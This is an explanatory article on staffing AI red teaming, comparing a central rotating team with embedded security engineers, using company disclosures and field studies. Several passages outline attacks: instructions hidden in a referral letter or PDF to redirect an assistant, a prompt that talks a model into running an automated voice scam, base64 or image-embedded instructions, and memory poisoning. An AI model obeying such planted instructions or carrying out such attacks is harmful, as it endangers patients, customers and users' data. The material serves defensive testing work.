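# Central and embedded red teams in organisations with several high-risk AI systems

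## What are a central red team and an embedded security engineer?

Red teaming means testing a system by acting as an attacker, or as an ordinary user who runs into a failure, to find harms before others do. An organisation that runs several AI systems can keep one central red team, outside the groups that build the systems, and send it from system to system. Or it can embed a full-time security engineer in each product team (the group that builds and maintains one AI system) to test that team's system. It can also mix the two.

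Red teaming is much older than AI. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency had red teams work on the security of classified systems. Microsoft officially established its AI red team in 2018, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025).

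The term "red teaming" has taken on a looser meaning in AI. The US standards agency NIST, in its glossary entry on *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, describes "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", which covers nearly any organised search for faults. The *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2024), from Japan's AI Safety Institute, uses the term more narrowly, for evaluating a system's defences from an attacker's viewpoint. Microsoft's testers also play people with no bad intent, and Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful output is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when an attacker obtains it. The wider sense suits systems that make decisions about people, because loan applicants and patients rarely attack a system but can still be harmed by it.

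In popular usage, red-teaming also means typing prompts into a chatbot until it produces something it shouldn't. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describes this usage in *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* and objects to it in *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean* because it leaves out every AI system that is not a language model. A typical credit-scoring model, for example, takes in a row of figures and returns a number, and it needs testing even though it has no chat window.

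### Red teaming, penetration testing and benchmarks

Suppose a hospital runs an assistant that reads patients' messages and records and suggests how urgently each person needs care. Three kinds of test on it would look like this:

- **Benchmark:** the hospital runs 1,000 old cases through the assistant, each with a known right answer, and counts how often the two agree.
- **Penetration test:** a tester tries to get into the patient database behind the assistant with a stolen service password.
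- **Red-team exercise:** a tester hides a sentence in a referral letter telling the assistant to mark the case as routine, and watches whether a patient with chest pain drops down the queue. A colleague plays a frightened patient who describes the same pain in slang.

A benchmark gives a score that people can compare across models and over time. Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish benchmarks from red teaming mainly by the harms each can find. Benchmarks measure harms that people already have a notion of, while red teaming takes far more human effort and can uncover new ones. These discoveries can then go into the next benchmark. OpenAI's *Red teaming* documentation makes a similar distinction, in which evaluations measure whether a system behaves as intended and red teaming probes adversarial, abusive or unexpected inputs. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that automated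 tools blur the difference, because they now send large sets of attack prompts and count the successes.

The boundary with penetration testing is more contested. In one of NIST's several definitions of penetration testing, assessors "attempt to circumvent or defeat the security features of a system", usually under set constraints. The hidden sentence in the referral letter does not defeat a password or break into a server. Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026), in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, describe the same pattern in an assistant that ranks security alerts. An attacker plants instructions in material that the assistant later retrieves, and a serious incident never reaches a human analyst. They would widen "penetration" to include such cases, provided that the attacker has a feasible route and the system fails at its intended job. Majumdar and colleagues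 would rather keep red teaming as the broader activity, one that includes questions outside penetration testing, such as whether the hospital should use AI for triage at all. The dispute is partly about labels, but on either view, testing only for break-ins will miss important failures.

### The model and the system around it

Under both views, testers should look beyond the model. Majumdar and colleagues distinguish micro-level red teaming, which tests the model alone, from macro-level red teaming, which tests the whole system throughout its life. Micro-level testers look for the limits of what the model can do, odd inputs that cause unexpected behaviour, and risks the model would carry into any product. Macro-level testing covers seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. A macro-level tester at the hospital would ask at the data stage whether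 the records underrepresent some groups of patients, and at retirement what happens to the stored messages. Majumdar and colleagues complain that current practice concentrates on the micro level.

In one Microsoft operation, testers found a weakness in the connections between a language model, ordinary code and a data store, which a test of the model alone would have missed. They first used prompts in a language with little training data to find out which internal functions an application could call. They then planted instructions that made the application write a script to run those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data.

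*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general reason: parts that are each safe on their own can combine into an unsafe whole, and a system with insecure parts can still be secure if the right controls surround them. In the hospital, a well-behaved model can still do a lot of damage if the software gives it the wrong patient's record, and a model that obeys hidden instructions does less damage if a nurse has to confirm every downgrade.

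Few published exercises seem to test both AI components and ordinary software. Sinha and colleagues draw on a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on conventional cyber red teams. None of the cyber papers reported an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported scanning or exploiting the ordinary software, or a planning stage with the system's owner. Published papers don't fully reflect what companies do (Microsoft's team tests both), but the gap suggests that few people can do the whole job.

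Macro-level testing requires both attack knowledge (of methods and tools) and system knowledge (of one system's design, data, users and history). Attack knowledge is useful on many systems, while system knowledge mostly applies to only one. Much of the disagreement over central and embedded testers is about which kind is harder to get and easier to lose.

### What makes a system high-risk

An AI system is high-risk if its failure can seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. The risk depends more on how the system is used than on the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that the same language model could help with creative writing or summarise patient records, and that summarising patient records carries much greater risk.

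In the European Union "high-risk" is also a legal category. Annex III of the EU AI Act lists uses that fall into it, among them:

- judging people's creditworthiness, though not detecting financial fraud
- filtering job applications and evaluating candidates
- triaging emergency patients.

A bad credit score can prevent someone from getting a home loan, and a faulty hiring filter can exclude a whole group of applicants without anyone noticing. Triage systems count as high-risk because they make decisions in situations critical to people's life and health, according to the EU AI Act's recitals. A system with a listed use can still fall outside the category if it poses no significant risk, for example because it does not significantly affect the outcome of a decision, according to *High risk AI systems* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The rules for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027,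 according to the European Parliament's research service in *AI Act* (2025), after a 2026 amendment postponed them.

A bank might run a credit model, a hiring filter and a customer chatbot at once. These systems have different data, users and ways of failing, which makes it hard to decide how to staff their security testing.

### One operation, start to finish

An operation is one red-team exercise, from agreeing its scope to reporting its findings. The fix and the retest come afterwards, and whether the exercise did any good depends on them. Published guides divide an operation differently. *Red teaming for gen AI harms*, from the UK regulator Ofcom, has four steps, the 2025 edition of AISI Japan's guide has three processes, and the *GenAI Red Teaming Manual*, from the security foundation OWASP, has eight phases. The work is much the same in each, and at the hospital it might go as follows.

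The testers and the hospital agree on rules of engagement, which set what the testers may attack, which attackers they will imitate and where they must stop. They might agree to test a copy of the system that contains invented patients. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from the harm and working backwards, so the testers would begin with "an urgent patient waits too long" and look for ways to cause it.

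Before attacking a system, testers need details of the model, its uses and the setting in which it runs, according to OWASP's *AI security testing* guidance. They would find out which records the assistant can read, who can add documents to them, and whether staff ever overrule its suggestions. A visiting tester has to ask about most of this, while a tester who already works on the system knows it.

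In the **attack** step, the testers try the hidden instruction, the slang and whatever else the second step suggested. One success is weak evidence, since a generative model can produce a different output each time it gets the same input. When Microsoft's team tested an image generator for gender bias, it sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand.

A finding is a weakness that the testers have demonstrated and reported. Allahbakhsh and colleagues want a report to state what the attacker needs to be able to do, what the system did, how often the attack worked, which purpose of the system failed and what might help. According to Sinha and colleagues, the red team also has to argue fairly for how serious the risk is, and the system's owner has to work with the team on a remedy.

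**Fixing** a weakness is normally the product team's job. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and product teams have the resources to deal with them. Some fixes are routine. In one case, an outdated video-handling component let attackers use a crafted file to reach a service's internal resources, and the fix was to update the component and cut it off from the network. Many well-known AI weaknesses have no such patch. For over a decade, researchers have studied small image changes that fool classifiers, but they have made little progress on making the classifiers robust. The hospital may therefore have to limit the damage instead of fixing the model, perhaps by requiring a nurse's confirmation.

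After a fix, the testers retest by repeating the attack to see whether the fix works, and they check that it has not broken anything else. Majumdar and colleagues consider red teaming performative without this loop of attack, fix and retest. Microsoft went through several rounds of attack and mitigation on its Phi-3 language models.

### Two ways to place the tester

A central red team and an embedded security engineer differ in where they sit, whom they report to and how many systems they cover. In the simplest form of the central model, the testers sit together outside the product teams, report to someone such as the head of security, and cover all the organisation's systems in turn. In the simplest form of the embedded model, the engineer sits in one product team, reports to that team's manager and covers one system.

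The features tend to travel together, but nothing forces them to.

| Arrangement | Where the tester sits | Reports to | Systems covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Central team, plain form | Outside the product teams | Head of security | All, in turn |
| Embedded engineer, plain form | Inside one product team | Product team's manager | One |
| Embedded engineer with an outside manager | Inside one product team | Head of security | One |
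| Engineer on loan | Inside a product team for some months, then another | Head of security | Several |
| Central tester with a fixed assignment | Outside the product teams | Head of security | One |

The last three rows matter because people may credit a "central team" with an advantage that comes from only one of its features. If testers soften bad news when the product manager sets their pay, giving them a different manager might help, but moving their desks might not. If they miss faults because they don't know the system, it is worth checking where they sit and how many systems they cover.

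The closest published description of the embedded engineer comes from software security. In *The Importance of Security Logistics in Software Development*, ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, recommends that companies hire and train engineers who are fully dedicated to security and work with the product teams. This advice is about secure products in general, so applying it to AI red teaming is an inference.

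This engineer is easily confused with a security champion, partly because writers on software security often call champions "embedded" too. A champion is a developer or other non-specialist who looks after security in a team alongside their main job. OWASP says the champion may be a developer, a tester or a product manager, with a set number of hours a week for security. *Putting a Face to Software Security Champions*, by the industry group SAFECode, describes an active developer who can take problems to the security team and to management. The UK Health Security Agency's standard on *Security champions* requires at least one in each delivery team and does not expect them to be security experts. *Security Champion vs Application Security Engineer*, by the training company Practical DevSecOps, puts the time at 10 to 20% of the week. That is one vendor's figure, but even at 20%, an organisation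 with a champion in every team would get only a fifth of the testing time that embedded engineers would give it, from people with less training in attack.

Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of central and embedded red teaming on AI systems. The evidence has to come from what companies disclose about their own teams, from neighbouring fields such as software security, and from arithmetic. An organisation choosing between the two would want to know:

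- How many testers does each model need as the number of systems grows?
- How long does a system wait for a test, and how much of a visiting tester's time goes on getting to know it?
- How much attack knowledge does each model duplicate across teams, and how much system knowledge does it lose when a tester moves on or leaves?
- How free are the testers to report a serious problem shortly before a launch?
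- Which model gets more findings fixed and retested?
- Do automated testing tools change any of these answers?

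## How does a central team that rotates across systems work?

A central team works through a queue of requests from product teams. Someone ranks the systems by risk, and a lead assigns testers. The testers plan and run an operation, give their findings to the product team and move on to the next system. Nearly all public information about this cycle comes from companies describing their own teams, and outsiders can check very little of it.

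Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded Microsoft's AI Red Team in 2018, writes in SC Media's *An inside look at Microsoft’s AI Red Team* that its mandate was to make AI systems fail by any means necessary. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes the team as centralised and independent of product teams. Microsoft uses the team for its highest-risk systems, and product teams also test their own.

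### Requests and ranking

A central team can only test the systems it hears about. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), staff who plan a generative AI release answer a short set of factual questions, and software uses their answers to direct them to the requirements for that level of risk. This probably saves the experts a lot of reading, but it relies heavily on answers from people who may know little about AI risk. If a bank's HR department describes its hiring filter as a tool for sorting documents, the red team may never see it. Microsoft has added quality checks to make its routing more reliable.

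Microsoft gives some releases a closer review, which it calls Sensitive Uses. A release qualifies if its foreseeable use or misuse could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant injury, or restrict human rights. Microsoft's examples include a system that prioritises access to healthcare.

An early ranking is based on a plan that can change. NVIDIA ranks its products in two rounds, which may help with this. Its *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* describes a preliminary assessment at the design stage, which puts a product into a broad risk category, and then a detailed assessment of the product's architecture and the hazards of its particular use.

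Prominence can also distort the order in which a central team tests systems. Siva Kumar writes that if an executive has talked about a Copilot (Microsoft's brand of AI assistants) on stage, the red team has probably tested it. That is reasonable for products with millions of users, but how well known a system is remains a poor guide to how much harm it could do. If the chatbot is the bank's best-known AI system, a team that ranked by visibility would test it before the credit model, which determines who gets a mortgage.

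### Choosing the testers

When a system's turn comes, it needs testers who understand how it could hurt people. Microsoft's team has specialists in neuroscience, bioweapons and social psychology as well as security, and its members speak 17 languages, according to Siva Kumar. Even so, Bullwinkel and colleagues had to bring in subject specialists for several operations, because neither the testers nor a language model could judge how dangerous some of the output was.

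Microsoft acknowledges in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* that no single internal team can supply all the specialist, linguistic and regional knowledge that testing now needs. It has funded independent research at 18 university labs and is building a network of outside specialists who can join operations.

A bank with three testers would have much larger gaps. A tester who is good at manipulating chatbots may not know how a credit model can come to treat two groups of applicants differently. If the lead sends whoever is free, the operation can go smoothly and still miss the main risk.

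Attack knowledge also goes out of date, sometimes abruptly. Microsoft's team got access to GPT-4 in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and found that its existing tools, list of failure types and procedures no longer worked. Siva Kumar says the team essentially had to start again.

### Planning from the harm to the method

Microsoft's testers start from possible harms because Bullwinkel and colleagues think this makes an operation more likely to produce findings connected to real risks. The testers work out which harms are plausible by considering what the system can do and where people will use it.

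One operation examined whether a leading language model could run scams. The harm was clear, since victims lose money or have their identities stolen. The testers then worked out what a scammer would need.

1. They wrote a prompt assuring the model that nobody would be harmed, which got it to accept the task, and described persuasion tactics it could use.
2. They connected its output to software that turns text into natural-sounding speech.
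3. They connected its input to speech recognition, so that a victim could talk to it.

The result was a working automated scammer, built mostly from parts anyone could get. A tester who started from a list of known prompt attacks might have stopped after the first step, once the model had produced text agreeing to a harmful request.

Knowing what a system can do also saves time. Larger models can often read text in base64, an encoding that looks like gibberish to people, so an attacker can use it to hide instructions. A small model may not be able to read base64, so testing it for this attack would probably waste time.

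*How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026) describes testers on Google's AI Red Team first deciding who the attacker is, what that person can do and what they want, and only then thinking of ways to get it. This approach and Microsoft's will often lead to the same attack, but Microsoft's order leaves more room for failures that involve no attacker. For example, Microsoft's team has tested whether a chatbot responds badly to someone who mentions self-harm.

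Either plan can fail if the testers misunderstand the system. In Microsoft Research's *AI Testing and Evaluation*, Tori Westerhoff, who leads the red team's operations, says the team tailors its approach heavily to each engagement, based on what data and tools the system can reach and how much people trust it. If the bank's engineers forget to mention that the chatbot can look up loan applications, visiting testers may never try to make it reveal one.

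### Running the operation

A central team can do damage during an operation, especially if it attacks live systems it doesn't run. Google's rules of engagement limit its testers to systems that its parent company, Alphabet, fully owns and manages. The testers may not bribe, threaten or coerce anyone, or touch real customer data even when they find a way to reach it. They create synthetic accounts to attack instead. These accounts may lack the oddities of real ones, so some faults may not show up.

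Google's testers keep a detailed log of everything they do. The log protects them if something breaks, and it lets the company's defenders tell an exercise from a real attack. After each exercise, both sides go through the log to see what the defenders missed.

A rotating team can also easily stop testing too soon. In one Microsoft operation, a model that accepts both text and images usually refused typed requests for help with something illegal, but often complied when testers put the instructions on top of an image. A team with only enough time to try typed requests would have formed a much better impression of the model.

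### Handing over the findings

Microsoft's red team does not fix the problems it finds. Westerhoff compares it to an indicator light and the product team to the mechanic. Colleagues who protect Microsoft's shared platforms also build some of the fixes. This suits a rotating team because the people who maintain a system know its code and the testers are needed on other systems.

A product team may ignore the central team's findings, or fix only the example it was shown and leave the weakness in place. If testers show that a hidden sentence in a PDF can make the bank's chatbot reveal an account balance, the quickest response is to block that sentence, but an attacker can then reword it. Westerhoff wants product teams to fix the underlying pattern as well.

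Real fixes can take several measures and may introduce new risks. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore suggest that attacking and defending continually may work better than one round of red teaming. This is difficult for a team with other systems waiting, because the testers may be busy with one of them by the time a fix is ready. Unless someone has reserved time for a retest, it will probably be delayed.

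Microsoft's account of Copilot Cowork illustrates how a central red team and a product team can divide the work. Cowork is an AI agent, which carries out tasks for a user, such as sending emails and arranging meetings. The red team worked with the Sensitive Uses reviewers to identify its main risks, including instructions that an attacker plants in material the agent reads. The product team then ran its own evaluations and added protections. Cowork now needs the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user's original instructions already gave permission. Microsoft says its evaluations showed greater resistance to attack but gives no figures, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

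### What changes between visits

After the handover, the testers leave but the system keeps changing. The product team may switch to a new model, connect another data source or let the system take actions it could previously only suggest. Any of these changes can open a route of attack that didn't exist during the operation. For example, if a product team releases a new version every two weeks, which is not unusual, and the testers come once a year, they see one version in 26.

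Microsoft's red team tests a product before it reaches any users. Cowork went to a limited group of customers in late March 2026 and became generally available in June, and the product team used the months between to collect feedback and improve it. Unless the red team tested Cowork again, its work could not have covered the changes made in those months.

Some systems change without a new release. An assistant with a memory builds up information about its users, and an attacker can try to plant false information in that memory. Microsoft's red team has worked on this attack, known as memory poisoning. The company now says one-off assessments are less effective for systems like these and describes a shift towards continuous oversight, with more monitoring after release.

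Monitoring helps with weaknesses that testing missed or was done too early to find. Outside researchers discovered that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving the usual entry in a customer's audit log. A separate logging system had recorded the activity, so Microsoft could search more than 90 million security logs. It found no evidence that anyone had used the weakness to harm customers, and it repaired the audit log.

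A central team could also agree in advance on which changes require the testers to return. For the bank, these might include a new model, a new source of personal data and any new ability to act without a person's approval. The product team would still have to report the change and judge whether it was on the list, so the scheme would have the same weakness as the original request form.

### How much Microsoft's team gets through

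Microsoft has published several counts of its work, which cover different periods and different things.

| Period | Count | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 to October 2024 | Over 80 | Operations, on more than 100 products |
| 2024 | 67 | Operations |
| 2025 | More than 100 | Operations |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | Nearly 2,500 | Reviews of generative AI releases |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | More than 450 | Sensitive Uses reviews |

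The team's pace has clearly increased. If it spread its 67 operations evenly over 2024, it had done about 56 by the end of October. That leaves only about 25 for the three years before, assuming both publications count operations in the same way. The 2025 total is about 1.5 times the 2024 one. Automated tools account for some of the growth.

Setting the 2025 operations beside the nearly 2,500 reviews gives a ratio of about 4%. It would be easy to read this as "Microsoft red-teams 4% of its AI products", which would be wrong for a few reasons:

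- The periods overlap by only six months. If the number of operations kept growing at the same rate, the team would have run around 125 between July 2025 and June 2026, which makes 5%.
- One operation can cover several products. The older figures work out at about 1.25 products per operation. Applying that as well brings the ratio to about 6%.
- Microsoft variously calls the 2,500 items releases, cases, and features or products. If one product went through review five times, it may count five times.
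- Most releases may not need a full operation. A new button in an assistant that the team has already tested is a different matter from a new model.

The first two corrections make little difference. The third could make a large one, but nobody can calculate it from the published totals. The fourth matters most because a central team is supposed to be selective, so an outsider would mainly want to know the share of *high-risk* systems that get an operation.

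The Sensitive Uses reviews are a closer match for that. The hundred operations are equal to about 22% of the 450 reviews. This comparison is still rough, because the red team also tests general-purpose models that may never go through a Sensitive Uses review, and nearly 30% of the reviews were for systems built for particular customers. But Microsoft has committed to independent red teaming of all its high-risk AI systems before deployment. If every Sensitive Uses case counted as high-risk, the red team could not have met that commitment alone with one operation per system. Presumably the company defines high-risk more narrowly, or other testers do some of the red teaming. It also employs ten outside firms with general expertise in AI risk and red teaming.

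In 2024 the team also taught red teaming to 1,500 people inside and outside the company and ran research operations on new kinds of AI system, so a count of operations understates its workload. The wait for a test depends on the number of testers as well as the number of requests.

### How NVIDIA and Google organise theirs

NVIDIA puts security testers and data scientists together in one AI red team, as part of its information security work. Its method would let it divide an assessment by skill, with the existing security team looking for ordinary software flaws, machine-learning researchers attacking the model and a responsible-AI team exploring harm and abuse. NVIDIA prefers to keep these people in the same team or in neighbouring ones. It says they learn more that way, and that security testers now contribute to academic papers while data scientists get credit for CVEs, entries in a public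 catalogue of software flaws. The company offers no measurements to support its view that they learn more. Still, few testers can do both jobs, so putting the two groups side by side seems sensible.

NVIDIA uses one framework for all its assessments, whoever carries them out. This helps when testers rotate, because the next tester can see what the last one covered.

NVIDIA's more recent disclosures suggest that its red team is only one source of testing. According to its *Sustainability Report Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), the company has given its developers third-party tools for independent tests of high-risk models, and models and datasets need approval before release. Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that NVIDIA is hiring for a new safety and security team that will assess AI agents before deployment and build tools to patch software flaws automatically. If so, one central team will work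 on both finding and fixing problems, tasks that Microsoft keeps separate.

Google has two central teams, divided by type of harm. Its AI Red Team simulates people who attack AI systems, from government hackers to malicious employees, and Google says it also recommends improvements. Its Content Adversarial Red Team deals with what the systems produce. A product can therefore need a visit from both, and a product team could wrongly assume that one visit covered everything.

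The AI Red Team also works with Google's older, conventional red team. Some attacks on AI require access to an internal system first, so the conventional team may break in and give the AI Red Team the access it needs to attack the model or its training process. Fabian and Rosenblatt argue that this is realistic because real attackers don't care how a company arranges its departments.

Google's Content Adversarial Red Team completed over 350 exercises in 2025, across text, images, audio, video and agents, according to The AI Track's *Google Publishes 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*. That is more than three times the minimum number of operations Microsoft reports for that year, but the counts don't show which company tests more because the sizes of the exercises and operations are unknown. An exercise might be a few days of testing one kind of content, while a Microsoft operation can cover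 several products and combine a software break-in with attacks on a model.

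## How does one embedded security engineer per product team work?

An embedded engineer stays with one system and so can follow the changes that a central team misses between visits. The engineer goes to the product team's meetings, reads its code and tests each release while the team is building it.

No company seems to have published a full account of one embedded engineer red-teaming one AI system. The closest evidence comes from ordinary software security. *Understanding Roles and Responsibilities*, a chapter by Adkins, Vesuna and colleagues in a Google book, suggests bringing in specialists for a design review at the start of a project, audits as the work goes on and tests that look for weaknesses. An engineer in the product team can do all three and help with the fixes.

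### One release at the hospital

Suppose the hospital's triage assistant is about to gain the ability to book appointments by itself.

At the design review, the engineer would ask what the assistant needs permission to do. It can book appointments without permission to cancel other people's, and if the product team withholds that permission, no attacker can trick the assistant into using it. *An Analysis of the Role of Situated Learning* (Tuladhar, Lende and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar case from eight months of fieldwork inside a software company. A customer wanted access to a product's internal settings, and the first design assumed that only support staff would use the feature. An engineer with a security background pointed out that an attacker might use it to run commands and gain extra privileges. The feature turned out to need less access than the design gave it, and the team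 shelved the design. A visiting tester usually arrives after such decisions, when changing them means rewriting software.

**Threat modelling** means listing who might attack a system and how. The hospital's list should cover ordinary users too, and might have these entries:

- a patient who words messages to get an earlier appointment
- an outsider who hides an instruction in a referral letter to fill a clinic's calendar with fake bookings
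- a receptionist who uses the assistant to look up a neighbour's appointments
- a confused patient who books three times and takes places that others need.

A visiting tester can write a list like this from documents and interviews, but won't be there to update it when the plans change. The embedded engineer doesn't know everything about the system either. In Tuladhar and colleagues' study, the engineer had been with the team for more than a year and a half, and some of the proposed solutions still did not fit the product.

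**During development**, the engineer reads new code and attacks unfinished versions. At the hospital, the engineer would have reason to try the hidden sentence again after each change to the assistant's standing instructions. In the company that Tuladhar and colleagues studied, the engineer noticed that a colleague had misused an encryption library, and the team found that the mistake could have made the product run out of memory. The same team installed a scanner for known flaws in third-party code, but turned it off by default because it kept stopping developers from merging their work. An embedded engineer would hear about that decision when a visiting tester might not, although in this team having an embedded engineer didn't keep the scanner on.

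**Before release**, the engineer runs a full operation against the finished version. A central team also does this, and may do it better because its testers practise on more systems.

An embedded engineer can help write the fixes, while a visiting tester hands over a report. *Case Study*, by Tabriz, Landers and Blankinship, describes how this worked on Google's Chrome browser. In 2010, Google started rewarding outsiders who reported weaknesses in Chrome, and many reports came in. Chrome had few developers, and they did not yet know all the code it had taken from an older project, so its security team often found it quickest to learn the code and fix the bugs itself. Tabriz and colleagues argue that security staff who only report bugs can lose touch with how hard it is to fix them. Microsoft's AI red team, by contrast, leaves fixing to others.

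The engineer **retests** after the fix and again after any later change that might undo it. On an AI system, this work continues after launch. Chromium's *Chrome Security 2026 Q1 Update* (2026) describes an AI security team that is adjusting Chrome's defences for an agent that browses the web for users. The team bases the adjustments on how people have used the agent since launch and has built more sets of attacks to test the defences. One engineer would get less done than Chrome's team, but a central team with other systems waiting would struggle to do this work at all.

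### Amazon's Security Guardians

The most concrete figures on security people inside product teams come from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. In its Security Guardians programme, developers volunteer to look after security in their own teams. In 2023 AWS reported that with the programme, security reviews produced 22.5% fewer medium- and high-severity findings and took about 26.9% less time.

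Every AWS product needs an independent security review before launch. Guardians start threat modelling early, take part in testing, and check their team's submission before a central security engineer does the final review. The reviewer AWS assigns can block a release. Because Guardians don't do the final review of their own teams' work, the drop in findings is more believable.

The time saving reported in AWS's *How to build a Security Guardians program to distribute security ownership* applies to reviews that involved a Guardian, which suggests a comparison with reviews that did not. AWS does not say how many reviews there were, what period they covered, or whether the two groups of products were equally difficult.

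AWS did not assign Guardians at random, which could bias the results. It began with people its security engineers already knew were interested in security, and their teams might have had fewer findings even without a Guardian. AWS also recommends choosing teams with unusually risky products as one way to start such a programme. If it did this itself, the bias could be in the opposite direction.

The drop in findings is also ambiguous. AWS believes that teams with Guardians deal with problems earlier, which leaves fewer for the final review. But findings could also fall if a well-prepared submission made the reviewer less suspicious. The time saving shows that products got through review faster, not that developers fixed weaknesses faster.

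Guardians are much closer to security champions than to embedded engineers. On average they spend 3.5 hours a month on general security work, and each review takes about four hours. A Guardian with one review a month would spend 7.5 hours on security, or about 5% of a 160-hour working month. A full-time engineer would have about 20 times as long. If even part of the improvement is real, that's encouraging for the embedded model, but it doesn't show how much the extra time would add. AWS mentions embedding security engineers as an alternative and thinks it can work better where reporting lines and accountability are important, but has published no figures for this.

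### Studies of champions

Academic studies of champions are less encouraging than Amazon's figures. *Security Champions Without Support* (Gutfleisch, Schöps et al., 2023) followed a large e-commerce company that appointed champions in five development teams. The teams' adoption of secure practices, measured with an OWASP scoring model, varied widely. In 15 interviews with champions and developers, the researchers found that the champions differed in knowledge and commitment but agreed that the company's managers and security experts gave them too little support.

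*Facilitating Security Champions in Software Projects* (Nguyen-Duc, Cruzes and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 73 champions at the Norwegian software company Visma, along with 11 interviews. Volunteers and people assigned to the role had notably different motivations and tasks. Amazon's results come from volunteers, so they may not apply to a bank that assigns someone the job.

A full-time engineer may also be more than some teams need. Weir, Blair and colleagues argue, from a case study of one commercial team, that less than two days of a facilitator's time and half a day of the team's can significantly improve its software security. If so, some of the benefit of an embedded engineer may come simply from getting developers to talk about security. Such conversations would not replace repeated attacks on a high-risk system, but they make a champion look like better value for a low-risk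 one.

### Visiting consultants and a resident engineer

Two field studies come closer to the choice between visiting and embedded testers, although both involved conventional software.

*Penetration Tests a Turning Point in Security Practices?* (Türpe, Kocksch and Poller, 2016) followed a 37-person product team for a year after outside consultants tested its software. The consultants attacked the product for two months and reported 56 vulnerabilities, 24 of them critical. A month after handing over the results, they came back to run a three-day workshop.

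Before the workshop, the developers had fixed only about 4% of the vulnerabilities, and eight of the 12 people who answered a questionnaire had not yet reviewed the results. In the two months after the workshop, the team fixed about 77%. Türpe and colleagues could not tell whether the face-to-face workshop or the release schedule led to the increase.

The team's habits hardly changed. Managers wanted to reduce the number of open issues, and once it fell, attention returned to new features. No one on the team had a security role, and developers could not name anyone responsible for the product's security. Poller, Kocksch and colleagues (2017) report what appears to be the same case. Team members admitted they needed to change their routines but defended the structure that stopped them from doing so.

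Practitioners quoted in *Collaborative Application Security Testing for DevSecOps* (2022) recommend embedding security staff in development teams, partly because it makes clearer who owns security. The team that Tuladhar and colleagues studied had such a person, although he also did normal development work. For the first three months, he and a colleague worked through compliance tasks separately from the rest of the team, and this had no visible effect on how the team developed software.

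He had already reported several of the weaknesses, and nothing had happened. That changed when he shared a threat model and asked the whole team to score the risk of each one. Anyone whose score differed from the others' had to explain why. He and the researcher also built working attacks to demonstrate some of the weaknesses.

| | Visiting consultants (Türpe and colleagues) | Resident engineer (Tuladhar and colleagues) |
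| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of study | One year | Eight months |
| Weaknesses reported | 56 | 15 |
| Progress on fixes | About 81% fixed within two months of the workshop | Eight approved for fixing, six of them scheduled |
| Change in developers' habits | Very little | Some developers raised security problems and added checks unprompted |

The consultants did better on fixes than the embedded engineer, contrary to what supporters of embedding would expect, but the comparison isn't fair. The consultants' client had paid for a list of vulnerabilities and its managers were counting them, while the embedded engineer had to compete for time with features that customers wanted. Customer requests delayed two security tasks that the team had already scheduled, and another fix had to wait because about 20 customer sites were still using an old system.

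The resident engineer seems to have had more influence on what developers did next. Several started checking users' input for dangerous content without being told to, and one warned another team about a possible flaw in its application. This suggests that a visit can be enough to fix a list of weaknesses, while a lasting change in how a team builds software may need someone who stays. But each study covered only one team and had no comparison group. Management had also begun pushing for secure development shortly before Tuladhar and colleagues' fieldwork, and the researcher helped find and demonstrate weaknesses, so the changes can't all be credited to the engineer.

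*An Ethnographic Understanding of Software (In)Security* gives another reason to put security experts in development teams. Two doctoral students worked inside a software company for a total of a year and a half. They found that developers sometimes introduced or overlooked vulnerabilities on purpose because they had trouble managing the different parties' responsibilities. An outsider might report such a weakness as a mistake and recommend training, which would not help much. The study recommends that security experts work side by side with developers. The same US government grant supported this study and Tuladhar and colleagues' study, so the two are not entirely independent evidence.

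### Does being close make fixes faster?

Embedding one security engineer in each product team probably works in some cases, but nobody seems to have measured it in comparable teams. In *Scaling Security*, the consultancy Equal Experts says that specialists who sit with product teams often reduce the time it takes to resolve critical issues, but it gives no data.

Chrome's security team used hacking contests to test whether it could release a critical fix in under 24 hours, and it could. Tabriz and colleagues give much of the credit to the managers who ran Chrome's releases and worked closely with the security team. An embedded engineer would build that kind of relationship more easily than a visiting one.

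An embedded engineer should help the hospital most when a fix depends on knowing the system. If the assistant sometimes books the wrong clinic after reading a strange referral letter, the engineer may already know which part of the software to check. Embedding should help less when the obstacle is the team's priorities. In Tuladhar and colleagues' study, after the team had put a few security tasks into a work plan, the lead developer suggested adding some "real tickets", which suggests that the security tasks were seen as less important.

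### When the engineer leaves or is ill

If the hospital's team releases every two weeks and its engineer takes five weeks off a year, two or three releases will go out without the usual tests. If the engineer resigns and a replacement takes six months to arrive, 13 will. The five weeks and six months are assumptions, but AWS finds that security professionals take much longer to hire than other technical staff. Mattukat, Langstrof and Lichter (2025), in *Challenges in Developing Secure Software*, interviewed 19 experts from 12 companies and found that a lack of skilled people made the companies' other security problems worse.

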